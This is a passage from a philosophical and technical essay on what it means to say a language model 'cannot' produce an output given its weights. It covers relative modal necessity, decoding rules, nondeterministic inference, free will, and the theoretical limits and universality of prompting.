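The version of the principle with a single base does hold for "its weights, whatever they are". Every world accessible from u has the same weights as u, so the same worlds are accessible from it. But the principle fails if the base allows for small changes. Suppose we ask what the unit can output after someone changes one of its three numbers by at most 0.5. In u the score on (1,0) is −0.5. One change can raise it to 0, which is not above 0, so the unit still cannot output 1. A second change of the same size can raise the score to 0.5. As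 with the smartphone, the unit cannot output 1 now, but one permitted change would put it in a state from which it could.

### Claims about laws that nobody can state

Humberstone's remedy was a new kind of constant that is true or false of a pair of worlds. For physical necessity, it holds of worlds x and y if the laws of x are true in y. Logicians may not substitute it for an ordinary proposition, so they can no longer derive the mixed principle. Hale and Leech object that □ then no longer always obeys the usual axioms, which makes it hard to call it logical necessity. They also object to turning a claim about what physics rules out into a claim about relations between worlds. The second objection will not trouble anyone who treats worlds as a formal device, but the first identifies a real drawback.

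Their own main objection to the standard account is a different one, which they think had gone unnoticed. Smiley's way of defining physical necessity begins, "Let C be the conjunction of the laws of physics." But the formula □(C → p) includes C and leaves out the information that C is made up of laws. The definition also requires the speaker to be able to state those laws, yet people who can't do so understand perfectly well the question of whether a human being could move unaided at 200 miles an hour.

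The complaint applies at least as strongly to a language model. Someone who says that a model cannot do a certain thing, given its weights, has almost certainly never looked at those billions of numbers. A customer can ask whether such a claim is true of a model whose weights the company keeps secret. On Smiley's account, the customer would be asking about a proposition they have no way to state.

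Hale and Leech first consider keeping C but adding a clause that C is a law. This blocks the mixed principle, because a proposition that is a law here might be true only by accident elsewhere. The speaker would still have to state C, however. So they replace C with a variable. Let Φ(q) mean that q is a proposition of the relevant kind, for example a law of physics:

p is Φ-necessary if and only if ∃q(Φ(q) ∧ □(q → p))

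In words, some proposition of the relevant kind strictly implies p. For the perceptron, Φ(q) could mean "q correctly states one of the unit's weights". The customer is then asking whether the true statements about the weights, whatever they are, rule out the output.

One more adjustment is necessary. The statement that w1 = 1 does not settle the answer on (1,0), and neither does the statement that b = −1.5. Together they do, but the formula above allows only one q. Hale and Leech therefore allow any finite number of them:

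∃q1 … ∃qn(Φ(q1) ∧ … ∧ Φ(qn) ∧ □(q1 ∧ … ∧ qn → p))

### Roberts on worlds without laws

Roberts agrees that this improves on Smiley but argues that it fails when there are no propositions of the relevant kind. Suppose that Φ(q) means "q correctly describes a filter on the model's output", and that one copy of the model has no filters. Then nothing is necessary relative to the filters, not even that the copy either prints the file or doesn't, because there is no q to imply it. Since p is possible when its negation is not necessary, everything is possible relative to the filters, including that the copy both prints the file and doesn't.

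David Makinson had pointed out to Hale and Leech that, on their definition, logical truths would not be physically necessary in a world without physical laws. They replied that this seems wrong only to people who think of necessity in terms of worlds. Roberts answers that the objection does not depend on worlds. Logical necessity is absolute because whatever is logically necessary is necessary in every other sense too, and a definition that gives this up leaves "absolute" without its usual meaning. Roberts has the stronger argument, because nobody needs a theory of worlds to see that removing the filters should not make contradictions possible.

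Roberts instead defines necessity using the weakest proposition that strictly implies all the laws, meaning the one that every other such proposition strictly implies. A proposition p is necessary relative to the laws when this weakest proposition strictly implies p. If there are finitely many laws, the weakest proposition is their conjunction. If there are none, it is a tautology, true in every world. Applied to filters, the definition implies that when there are none, everything logically possible, and nothing else, is possible relative to them.

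A model with three worlds, 0, 1 and 2, in which propositions are sets of worlds, shows why the unwanted principles no longer follow. World 0 has two laws, {0, 1} and {0, 1, 2}, and world 1 has only the law {0, 1, 2}. Let p be {0, 1}. The laws of world 0 are all true only in worlds 0 and 1, and p is true in both, so p is necessary in world 0. In world 1, the only law is true in all three worlds, and p is false in world 2, so p is not necessary in world 1. Since world 1 is accessible from world 0, p is necessary in world 0 but not necessarily necessary there.

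Roberts also proves that the definition captures exactly the necessities that logicians can represent with an accessibility relation. The proof assumes that the same propositions exist in every world and that any set of them has a weakest proposition implying them all. In effect, this returns the standard account to Kratzer's version, in which the modal base f(w) could differ from world to world. If f(w) is the set of laws in w, then ⋂f(w) is the weakest proposition that implies them, and if f(w) is empty, ⋂f(w) is the set of all worlds. Simplifying f to one fixed list introduced the mixed principle.

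### Fine's doubt about natural necessity

All these writers assume that physical or natural necessity is logical necessity relative to something, but Fine disagrees. He holds that metaphysical, natural and normative necessity are three separate forms, none of which can be defined in terms of another. If a law of nature is necessary only relative to the laws, it is necessary only in the way that anything is necessary relative to itself, and Fine thinks laws have more force than that.

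Leech replies that defenders of relative necessity may only want to distinguish natural necessity from absolute necessity, not reduce it to something else. Those who do want a reduction can say that we care about natural necessity because we care about laws, and that laws matter for some independent reason, such as their place in the best systematic description of nature. This position is coherent, but it will not satisfy anyone who shares Fine's sense that laws make things happen.

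Fine also gives a counterexample that uses two worlds. One has Newtonian laws and contains mass, which obeys an inverse square law. The other has "Schmewtonian" laws and contains schmass, which obeys an inverse cube law. Neither set of laws requires anything to exist, so an empty world is naturally possible from each. Schmass is naturally impossible in the Newtonian world, and Fine infers that it remains impossible in the empty world reached from there. But it should be possible in the empty world reached from the Schmewtonian one. The two empty worlds therefore differ in what is naturally possible, even though neither contains anything, so the facts about what a world contains cannot determine its natural necessities.

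Leech denies that two empty worlds are needed. If a world is naturally possible only when it contains no new kinds of thing, then only empty worlds are possible from an empty world, and schmass is not possible there. If instead a world is naturally possible when it obeys the laws of the starting world, then anything is possible from an empty world, which plausibly has no laws. Schmass is then possible there, even though it is impossible in a Newtonian world. Either account makes at least one of Fine's two claims false. To keep both, he would have to assume that whenever one world is possible from another, the reverse also holds, and Leech sees no reason to grant this for natural necessity.

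She adds that someone in the Newtonian world who asks what would still be necessary if nothing existed may be referring back to the Newtonian laws, while someone in the Schmewtonian world would be referring back to different laws. The two would then be using different bases, so they would not be disagreeing. This is the distinction between "these very weights" and "its weights, whatever they are", applied to laws.

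The counterexample therefore seems to fail, and Fine's broader doubt has little effect on claims about weights. Nobody supposes that a perceptron's weights have their own kind of necessity. Natural necessity is involved only in the assumption that the chips do the arithmetic correctly, and an engineer can include that assumption in the base without deciding what laws of nature are.

### Using "cannot, given the weights"

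None of this changes the truth of a plain claim about a system as it now is. The unit in u must output 0 on (1,0) under every definition above, whether a speaker names its weights or describes them. So an engineer who says "given its weights, it cannot output 1 on that input" does not have to choose between Hale and Leech's definition and Roberts's.

The choice matters when the claim has to cover another time or another training run. Suppose a company reports in March that its assistant, given its weights, cannot print a certain file in reply to a certain request. In June the company retrains the assistant and keeps the product's name. If "its weights" refers to the March weights, the claim is still true, but no customer uses those weights any more. If the phrase now refers to the June weights, the tests from March are no evidence for the claim. Attaching a version label to a saved copy of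 the weights removes the ambiguity and lets people name the weights without listing them.

A claim that a policy "cannot" act otherwise also needs to specify which changes to its weights are allowed. A policy that cannot do something with its current weights might be able to after one small change, or might need two.

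## Fixing the weights, the prompt and the random seed

If the weights and the prompt are fixed, a perceptron has only one possible answer, but a language model usually has many. Its weights give every token a score, and a separate decoding rule chooses among the tokens.

### From scores to tokens

Imagine a model with only three tokens: "Sorry", "No" and "Sure". A user asks for the confidential file, and the model computes scores of 4, 1 and −3 for these tokens as the first word of its reply. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score z and divides by the total:

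p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

The three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.72 and 0.05, which add up to about 57.4. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.952 for "Sorry", 0.047 for "No" and 0.0009 for "Sure".

Plain sampling picks each token with its softmax probability. Softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every token is possible at every step. If we hold fixed the weights, the prompt and plain sampling, the claim "it cannot begin with 'Sure'" is therefore false, since about one reply in 1,150 would begin that way. By the same reasoning, a model with an ordinary vocabulary can print the whole file, or any other text that fits within its length limit. If the file were ten tokens long and each token were as unlikely as "Sure", the probability would be below 1 in 10^30. The model can still print the file in the weak sense of "can", which also applies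 to a program that outputs random tokens.

Most systems let the operator set a temperature T, which divides every score before softmax. At T = 0.5 the probability of "Sure" falls below one in a million, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.024. In exact arithmetic, changing the temperature makes a token more or less likely but never impossible. But the usual 32-bit number format cannot store arbitrarily small numbers. At T = 0.05, "Sure" would be e^140 times less likely than "Sorry", and its probability would round to zero.

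Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so only "Sorry" is possible. Operators usually select it by setting the temperature to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that this value would make the formula divide by zero, so software treats it as a special case and takes the top token. If two tokens tie, the code typically picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

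Other rules discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the scores 4, 1 and −3 at temperature 1, the rules give:

| Decoding rule | Possible first tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | "Sorry", "No", "Sure" |
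| Top-k with k = 2 | "Sorry", "No" |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | "Sorry" |
| Greedy | "Sorry" |

Top-p leaves one token here because "Sorry" has a probability of 0.952, which is above the 0.95 threshold. At temperature 2 its probability is only 0.798, so top-p also keeps "No" if the software applies the temperature first. If the software discards tokens first, it still keeps only "Sorry". So to know whether the model can begin with "No" at temperature 2 and top-p 0.95, we also need to know the order of the two steps.

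Fixing the random seed removes whatever choice the rule leaves, but only if the sampling method is also fixed. A simple method is to draw a number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.952 the model outputs "Sorry", if it is between 0.952 and 0.999 the model outputs "No", and above that it outputs "Sure". A seed that gives u = 0.97 makes "No" the only possible token. According to *DiFR* (2025), most current software instead adds a random number to each score, scaled by the temperature, and takes the highest total. With that method, the same seed might give "Sorry".

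People can call a reply random and also say that it could not have been different, because only the second claim holds the random seed fixed. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a sample from a distribution until someone fixes the state of the random number generator, and as a function of the inputs after that.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same weights and prompt often produce different outputs even under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers and so needs no seed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Horace He and his colleagues sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical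 for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each score in a language model depends on many long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts and combine in various orders.

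Rounding could hardly close the gap between scores of 4 and 1, but it can reverse a near-tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model generated every later token from a different text.

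Yuan and colleagues measured how much this matters for test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They tested each model in three number formats, each under 12 configurations that covered two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, the standard deviation was zero. On another set of mathematics problems, over 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The scores of the two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by only about 2 points on the competition.

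These figures show that the output depends on more than the weights and the prompt, but sources disagree somewhat about why. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads, which would make even an exact repeat unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was the same to the last bit. They also point out that running a language model normally involves no operation whose order depends on which processor core finishes first.

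Their explanation is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

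Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, supports this second explanation. Repeated runs of many models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. Changing the number of other requests in the batch usually altered a request's results, but changing their content never did. The exceptions were some kernels for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order the cores finish and gave varying results even between exact repeats. Yuan's measurements also fit this explanation, because the 12 configurations differed in batch size and hardware.

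### What the full base has to contain

Thinking Machines Lab remarks that an inference server can be deterministic even though every user finds it nondeterministic. Both descriptions can be true because they hold different things fixed. The reply about Feynman cannot be different if we fix all the requests that the server is handling at that moment, but it can be if we fix only one user's request, because the number of other people using the server can still vary.

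So the engineer's base needs a correction. "Hardware that computes correctly" is too weak, because two GPUs can both be working as designed and still round differently. *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's report on its own system, shows both sides of this. With the seed and decoding rule fixed, 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU matched exactly. A different type of GPU changed the scores by about one part in ten million. An adequate base therefore has to include:

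- the prompt, the weights and the number format that stores them
- the decoding rule and the seed
- the type of GPU and the way several GPUs share the work
- the versions of all the software, including the kernels
- the batch size at each step

Even this assumes that the server does not change how it handles the prompt. *Vosti* (2026) lists several ways it might, such as processing a long prompt in pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. For the exceptional kernels that Cankaya found, the base would also need to include the order in which the cores finish, which can depend on how hot the chip is.

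Better engineering can shorten the list. Batch-invariant kernels remove batch size from it, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels designed to give identical results on different types of GPU. These methods can be slower. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, deterministic processing took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification at the time. But Cankaya notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, released a few months later, report using batch-invariant kernels with very little loss of speed.

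Without such measures, it is unsafe to claim that the model cannot say "New York City" at temperature zero, given this prompt. The chance of those words is 8 in 1,000 on each try, so someone who tried the prompt a hundred times would have about a 45% chance of never seeing them.

### The fatalist and the determinist

Once everything on the list is fixed, the model has only one possible output, so it is true that it cannot do otherwise. The same is true of every run of any deterministic program. If a model leaks the file, then with the same kinds of things fixed, it could not have refused. The claim therefore doesn't distinguish a model that protects the file from one that leaks it.

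This looks like the fatalist's trick of including the outcome itself among the facts held fixed. Lewis discussed a fatalist who argues that Lewis can't vote Republican next autumn because he isn't going to. The fatalist presents it as a fact about the past that, in 1548, it was already true that Lewis would not vote Republican in 1976. Lewis agreed that this is a fact, but answered that it is really about 1976 and that mentioning 1548 only disguises this. When we ask what a voter can do, we ordinarily leave out facts about how he will vote.

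A forecast can likewise make the outcome look like an earlier fact. If an engineer wrote on Monday that the model would refuse on Tuesday, the note existed on Monday, but whether it was correct depends on what the model did on Tuesday.

But no item on the list of weights, prompt, seed and hardware mentions the output, even in disguise, and an engineer could write down the whole list before the run. The output follows from the list only because of how the machine works. So Lewis's answer to the fatalist doesn't show that anything on the list is irrelevant.

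Incompatibilists, who hold that free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, make the same point about people. Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known version of their argument in 1975. Let P describe the state of the world at some time before anyone was born, let L state the laws of nature, and let a be something that a person does today:

1. If determinism is true, P and L together entail a.
2. Nobody can do anything about P.
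3. Nobody can do anything about L.
4. So nobody can do anything about a.

*Contextualism and Ability* reports that van Inwagen takes free will to be the power to act otherwise than one does, so for him the conclusion means that determinism rules out free will. He can agree with Lewis that the fatalist's fact about 1548 is not really about the past, whereas P is. The incompatibilist says that P and L always belong in the base when we ask whether someone was free, because we have to act within the past and the laws as they are.

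The argument depends on the principle that if we can do nothing about some facts, we can do nothing about what they entail. In a later paper, Lewis denied that the conclusion follows. He accepted that nobody can break a law of nature, but held that a person in a deterministic world may be able to raise her hand even if, had she raised it, some actual law would have been broken beforehand. Raising her hand would neither break that law nor cause the breach. Philosophers still dispute whether this is a real ability or only a way of describing a different world.

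We can decide what the full base is useful for in the case of a model without settling this dispute. If incompatibilists are right, the model cannot do otherwise, but neither can its builders if their world is deterministic. If incompatibilists are wrong, questions about ability call for a base that holds fewer facts fixed, and the claim about the full base does not answer them.

The claim is still useful for checking records. If the listed facts entail a certain output and a repeat run gives a different one, at least one of those facts must have been different in that run. An engineer trying to reproduce a leak can then look for what changed.

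### "Could" in a planning program

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers another way to leave room for "could" in a deterministic machine. It responds to the claim that a machine makes no choices because it could not have done anything else. Yudkowsky starts from simple planning programs, which have a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Such a program works out which states each action would lead to, then which states further actions would lead to, and labels them all as reachable. If the goal gets the label, the program has found a plan.

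Reachability carries over from one step to the next, so a driver who knows one route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley can count Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. The program has to treat the actions themselves as reachable from the start, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky proposes that "I could do X" means the speaker has labeled X reachable, having found a series of actions that would lead to X and that the speaker could take "if I wanted".

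A program can either send a file or ask a manager first. It calculates that sending the file would finish the job at once but break a company rule, while asking would take an hour and break no rule. It ranks keeping the rule above saving time, so it asks. The program uses no randomness, and anyone who knew its code and situation could predict the result. But to compare the two actions, it had to treat both as available.

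On this account, "it could send the file" and "it is impossible that it will send the file" are both true. Yudkowsky's example is a man whose mind works so that he will never choose to jump off a cliff. He could jump, but it is impossible that he will hit the ground. In Kratzer's terms, the two statements use different modal bases. The base for "could" contains the situation and the results of each action, and the base for "impossible" adds how the man or the program chooses.

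The computer scientist John McCarthy had already argued something similar in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), that a deterministic mechanism can choose by using a theory in which several actions are open. Both accounts explain why a deterministic system would need the idea of an alternative. They do not refute the incompatibilist, who can reply that this idea may be useful to a planner without giving it the power to act otherwise.

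The label can also be wrong. If someone disconnects the program from the network without updating its list of actions, it will still mark the file as something it can send. So a planner may be unable to do something it treats as reachable, even relative to a base that leaves out its method of choosing.

### Networks without an explicit search

Planners assume many different actions and work out their consequences before choosing one. Yudkowsky claims that every decision algorithm must do this, so nobody can write one that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. But the perceptron with weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5 computes one score and outputs 0 or 1 without working out what would follow from either answer. Someone could even replace a planner with a table that lists the action the planner would have chosen in each situation. The table would behave identically in every listed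 situation but would contain no reachable states.

Yudkowsky could reply that the perceptron and the table don't make decisions. That seems reasonable, but then his "could" depends on how a system arrives at its outputs, so we cannot determine whether the word applies to a system by testing its outputs alone.

Language models are a harder case because a model can score "Sorry", "No" and "Sure" without calculating what would happen if it output each token. Yudkowsky warns against confusing probability with reachability. A person who could have a heart attack at any time cannot have one whenever he wants to. Similarly, a 0.0009 probability of beginning with "Sure" under plain sampling does not show that anything inside the model treated that reply as an available choice.

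A trained network might still carry out something like a search within its layers, even though nobody programmed one. To find out whether a given network does this, we would have to examine its internal calculations, since we can't tell from its use of softmax. Some models also write out a comparison of several actions before answering. That text at least contains the alternatives that Yudkowsky's account requires, but it would count as the model's deliberation only if the comparison affects the answer.

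## Fixing the weights and letting the prompt and surrounding software vary

People who say that a language model cannot do something usually want the claim to be true of future requests as well as past ones, so they hold the weights fixed and let the prompt vary. Often they also let the decoding rule, filters and tools vary, because a company can change these without retraining the model. To judge such a claim, we first have to decide which parts of the running system count as the model.

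### What counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the function that its architecture and weights compute. This function takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary. They count everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens and any instructions a company inserts before the user's first message. They also set aside the hardware, because people rarely make claims about what GPT-4 can do on a particular type of GPU. This makes the function slightly idealised, since a server can give slightly different scores to the same tokens at different batch sizes.

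Their main reason for fixing only the weights is that testers vary the rest. Some tests read the scores directly without generating text. In one study they mention, splitting the input into tokens differently improved results on a collection of abstract puzzles.

They generalize this practice into a rule they call the "fixed point" perspective. If every evaluation of a model holds some feature of the surrounding software fixed, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention and think people should base it on what is useful for testing.

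Oddly, this rule can change what counts as part of the model even when nobody has altered the assistant. Suppose a company has only ever let people test its assistant with a filter switched on. The filter then counts as part of the model, but it stops counting if an outside laboratory later tests the assistant without it. This is acceptable for a convention, but it means two people may use one product name for different things. For example, a customer who reaches a model through a web page can usually vary only the prompt. On some customer-service pages the customer can't vary even that, because they pick a question from a menu and software writes the prompt.

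### A perfect filter

Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that blocks every reply of a certain harmful kind and never makes a mistake, though they acknowledge that real filters do. They conclude that the system of model and filter together lacks the ability to give such replies, while the model itself keeps it. Some philosophers would say that the filter "masks" the model's ability, as packing a glass in foam masks its fragility.

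The two verdicts use different bases. The harmful reply reaches a user in no accessible world if the base includes the filter, but in some if it doesn't. Anyone who copies the weights to another computer doesn't copy the filter with them, so the verdict that matters to that person is the one that leaves the filter out of the base.

Whether the claim is true also depends on which act it describes. A filter on outgoing text runs after the model has scored the tokens and the decoding rule has chosen them, so the harmful text exists on the company's server before the filter deletes it. If we hold that filter fixed, "it cannot show a user this text" is true, but "it cannot write this text" may be false. With a perfect filter on incoming requests, both may be true, because the network never receives the request.

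### One model with two scores

Surrounding software can also raise a model's performance. Suppose a laboratory tests one model on a set of puzzle games, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the puzzle's state to the model and carries out the model's moves. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with the first harness and 95% with the second.

The harnesses differ only in what they do when a game's history becomes too long for the model's input. The first drops the oldest moves. The second drops moves that changed nothing, so useful early moves stay in the input.

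Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model cannot solve more than about 60% of these puzzles. That may be true if the base includes the first harness, but it is false if the base includes only the weights, because the model scores higher with another harness. The fixed-point rule excludes the harness from the model because the laboratory varied it. Harding and Sharadin add that very complex surrounding software may amount to a new model, in which case the two scores would belong to two models. Here it seems better to describe one model with two harnesses, because deciding which text to keep is a way of choosing the prompt.

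However, the higher score may reflect the harness more than the weights. A harness that discarded the model's moves and called a separate puzzle-solving program would get a perfect score with any model. Running several other models in the same harness would show how much the harness contributes.

### Tokens that never win

A new prompt or harness may refute the claim that a policy "cannot" do something, even if the claim has held in every test so far. Ruling this out requires an argument that covers all inputs, and a short argument of this kind exists for some individual tokens.

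Before its final step, a language model turns the whole prompt into a list of d numbers, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of d numbers, its output vector w, which is part of the weights. To score a token, the model multiplies the matching numbers in w and h and adds up the results, written w·h. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle they form, including its inside.

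Suppose the output vector of token t lies in the convex hull of the others. Then there are numbers λ1 to λn, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that:

w_t = λ1·w1 + … + λn·wn

Multiplying both sides by h gives:

w_t·h = λ1(w1·h) + … + λn(wn·h) ≤ the largest of w1·h, …, wn·h

The score of t is an average of other tokens' scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them. This holds for every h, and therefore for every prompt. If t's vector is strictly inside the hull, t can tie for the highest score only when every number in h is zero.

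In an example with d = 2 and four tokens, the vector for "grey" is half the vector for "red" plus a quarter each of the vectors for "green" and "blue", so it lies inside the triangle formed by those three.

| h | "red" (4, 0) | "green" (0, 4) | "blue" (−4, −4) | "grey" (1, 0) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 1 | "red" |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | "green" |
| (−1, 0) | −4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | "blue" |
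| (−1, 1) | −4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | "green" |

In the first row h points in exactly the same direction as the vector for "grey", and "red" still wins.

With these weights and greedy decoding, the model therefore cannot output "grey", whatever the prompt. Plain sampling can produce it, since softmax gives "grey" a probability of 4.7% in the first row and at most about 26%, when h is near (0.12, −0.06). Top-k sampling with k = 2 can also produce it, because "grey" ranks second in the first row.

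The converse does not follow. A token outside the hull has the highest score for some h, but there may be no prompt that leads the network to compute that h.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit the condition to Demeter and colleagues (2020) and ask how often such tokens occur in models that people use. Many models complicate the question by adding a separate number, a bias, to each token's score. A large enough bias would give "grey" the highest score when h is zero, and a very negative bias can mean that a token outside the hull scores highest only when h is enormous. Grivas and colleagues therefore tested directly, for each token, whether any h gives it the highest score, assuming that every number in h lies between −100 and 100.

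They found tokens that can never win in 13 of 150 public models. All 13 were translation models from a group of 32 that the University of Helsinki's language technology researchers released. None of the seven language models they tested, which included BERT and GPT-2, had such tokens. The 13 models use biases, so the proof above does not directly cover them. It extends to them if the bias of t is no larger than the same weighted average of the other biases, because the inequality then still holds.

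Nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or meaningless fragments. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the stem of a capitalised Russian word for "preliminary". Even for these, the restriction probably did little harm, because a model that cannot output a particular token can usually still produce the same word by spelling it with other tokens.

Such tokens are also less likely when the output vectors are longer. With random vectors and a vocabulary of 10,000, Grivas and colleagues expected none once d was above about 30, and the models they tested had a d of at least 256. But trained vectors are not random, and the 13 models had a d of 512. The translation models also normally use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step, so a token that never ranks first might still be kept in second place. Grivas and colleagues leave open whether this happens.

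### What a prefix leaves unchanged

A prompt can also fail because of how a transformer combines tokens. In each attention layer, every position in the text receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The layer computes each vector's share of that average by applying softmax to raw scores, so the shares sum to 1.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), asked how these shares change when one of three kinds of material is added before the text. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens. A soft prompt consists of vectors that can take any real values and are trained while the weights stay fixed. A prefix supplies such vectors at every layer. A prefix can imitate either kind of prompt, so if no prefix can produce a result, no prompt in the same position can either.

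Suppose a position gives three words shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix adds one more term to the total that softmax divides by, but it does not alter the raw scores of the three words. If the prefix takes a share of 0.5, the words are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which are still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. In the paper's example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that. With a for the prefix's share and v for the vector it contributes, the layer's output becomes:

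new output = a·v + (1 − a)·old output

The text affects the size of a but not v, so a one-vector prefix can only pull the output towards one fixed vector. The researchers checked this on the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and found that the relative shares stayed the same.

They then trained small transformers on number tasks and tried to teach them others using a prefix alone:

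| Tasks in original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Any one of these | 90–98% |
| The same four, in a 40-layer model | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four, in a 40-layer model | Count how often each number occurs | 1% |

Changing the weights worked much better on the tasks where the prefix failed. Retraining all of the first model's weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. On the counting task, a small change to the weights of a four-layer model gave 92%, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values gave 0%. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from training but cannot add a completely new one.

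The evidence for this is uneven. The formula applies within a single layer, and the paper shows that a prefix in one layer can change the shares in the next. The 40-layer model's 1% score shows only that training did not find a prefix that works, not that none exists. The researchers say that they mostly studied toy problems and that the limits may not apply to large models.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from its training data and updates them on the prompt. This implies that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can remove. For example, suppose the training data came from two kinds of coin, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. An ideal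 predictor's forecast for the next toss is an average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each coin is given the tosses so far, so no sequence of tosses in the prompt can make it forecast heads at 95%. A real network only approximates this predictor, so an unusual prompt might still push its forecast above 80% or below 20%.

### A transformer that runs any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. The prompt does not depend on the function's input, which can be of any length. This result seems to contradict the limits above.

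The proof builds the transformer by hand. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine's instructions let it move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, and halt. This program, with its lines numbered from 0, swaps the digit at the current place on tape A:

0. If the digit is 1, go to line 3.
1. Write 1.
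2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.

The transformer carries out a program by recording each step as tokens, which it can read back to work out the next step. A separate procedure then extracts the answer from the record. The result depends on these intermediate steps, because transformers that answer at once cannot even compute whether the number of 1s in an input is odd. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and places no limit on the length of the record.

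Qiu and colleagues show that a transformer with certain weights can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, whereas Petrov and colleagues hold fixed the weights that training has produced and ask what prompts and prefixes can do with them. The first result does not establish whether any particular trained model can compute every such function, and some transformers certainly cannot. For instance, if a layer that every signal must pass through multiplies everything by zero, no prefix can restore the lost information.

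Petrov and colleagues also prove that, for any vocabulary, there is a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can assign any chosen one-token reply to each one-token request. This transformer looks up the reply in a table that the vector encodes, so it needs no new pattern of attention. The earlier *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise contains both a result about what prompts can do in principle and proofs of what they cannot do once the weights are fixed.

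Later work has added more positive results. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, returned to whether prompts and prefixes can change a model's behaviour in any way one likes. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), a specially designed eight-layer transformer approximates continuous functions with short prompts. These transformers too have weights that suit the purpose.

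However, the contrast between a given model and a specially built one does not cover every case. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that suitable soft prompts make a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights approximate any Hölder function (roughly, one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little). The soft prompt makes the network imitate a standard statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values, giving more weight to those nearby.

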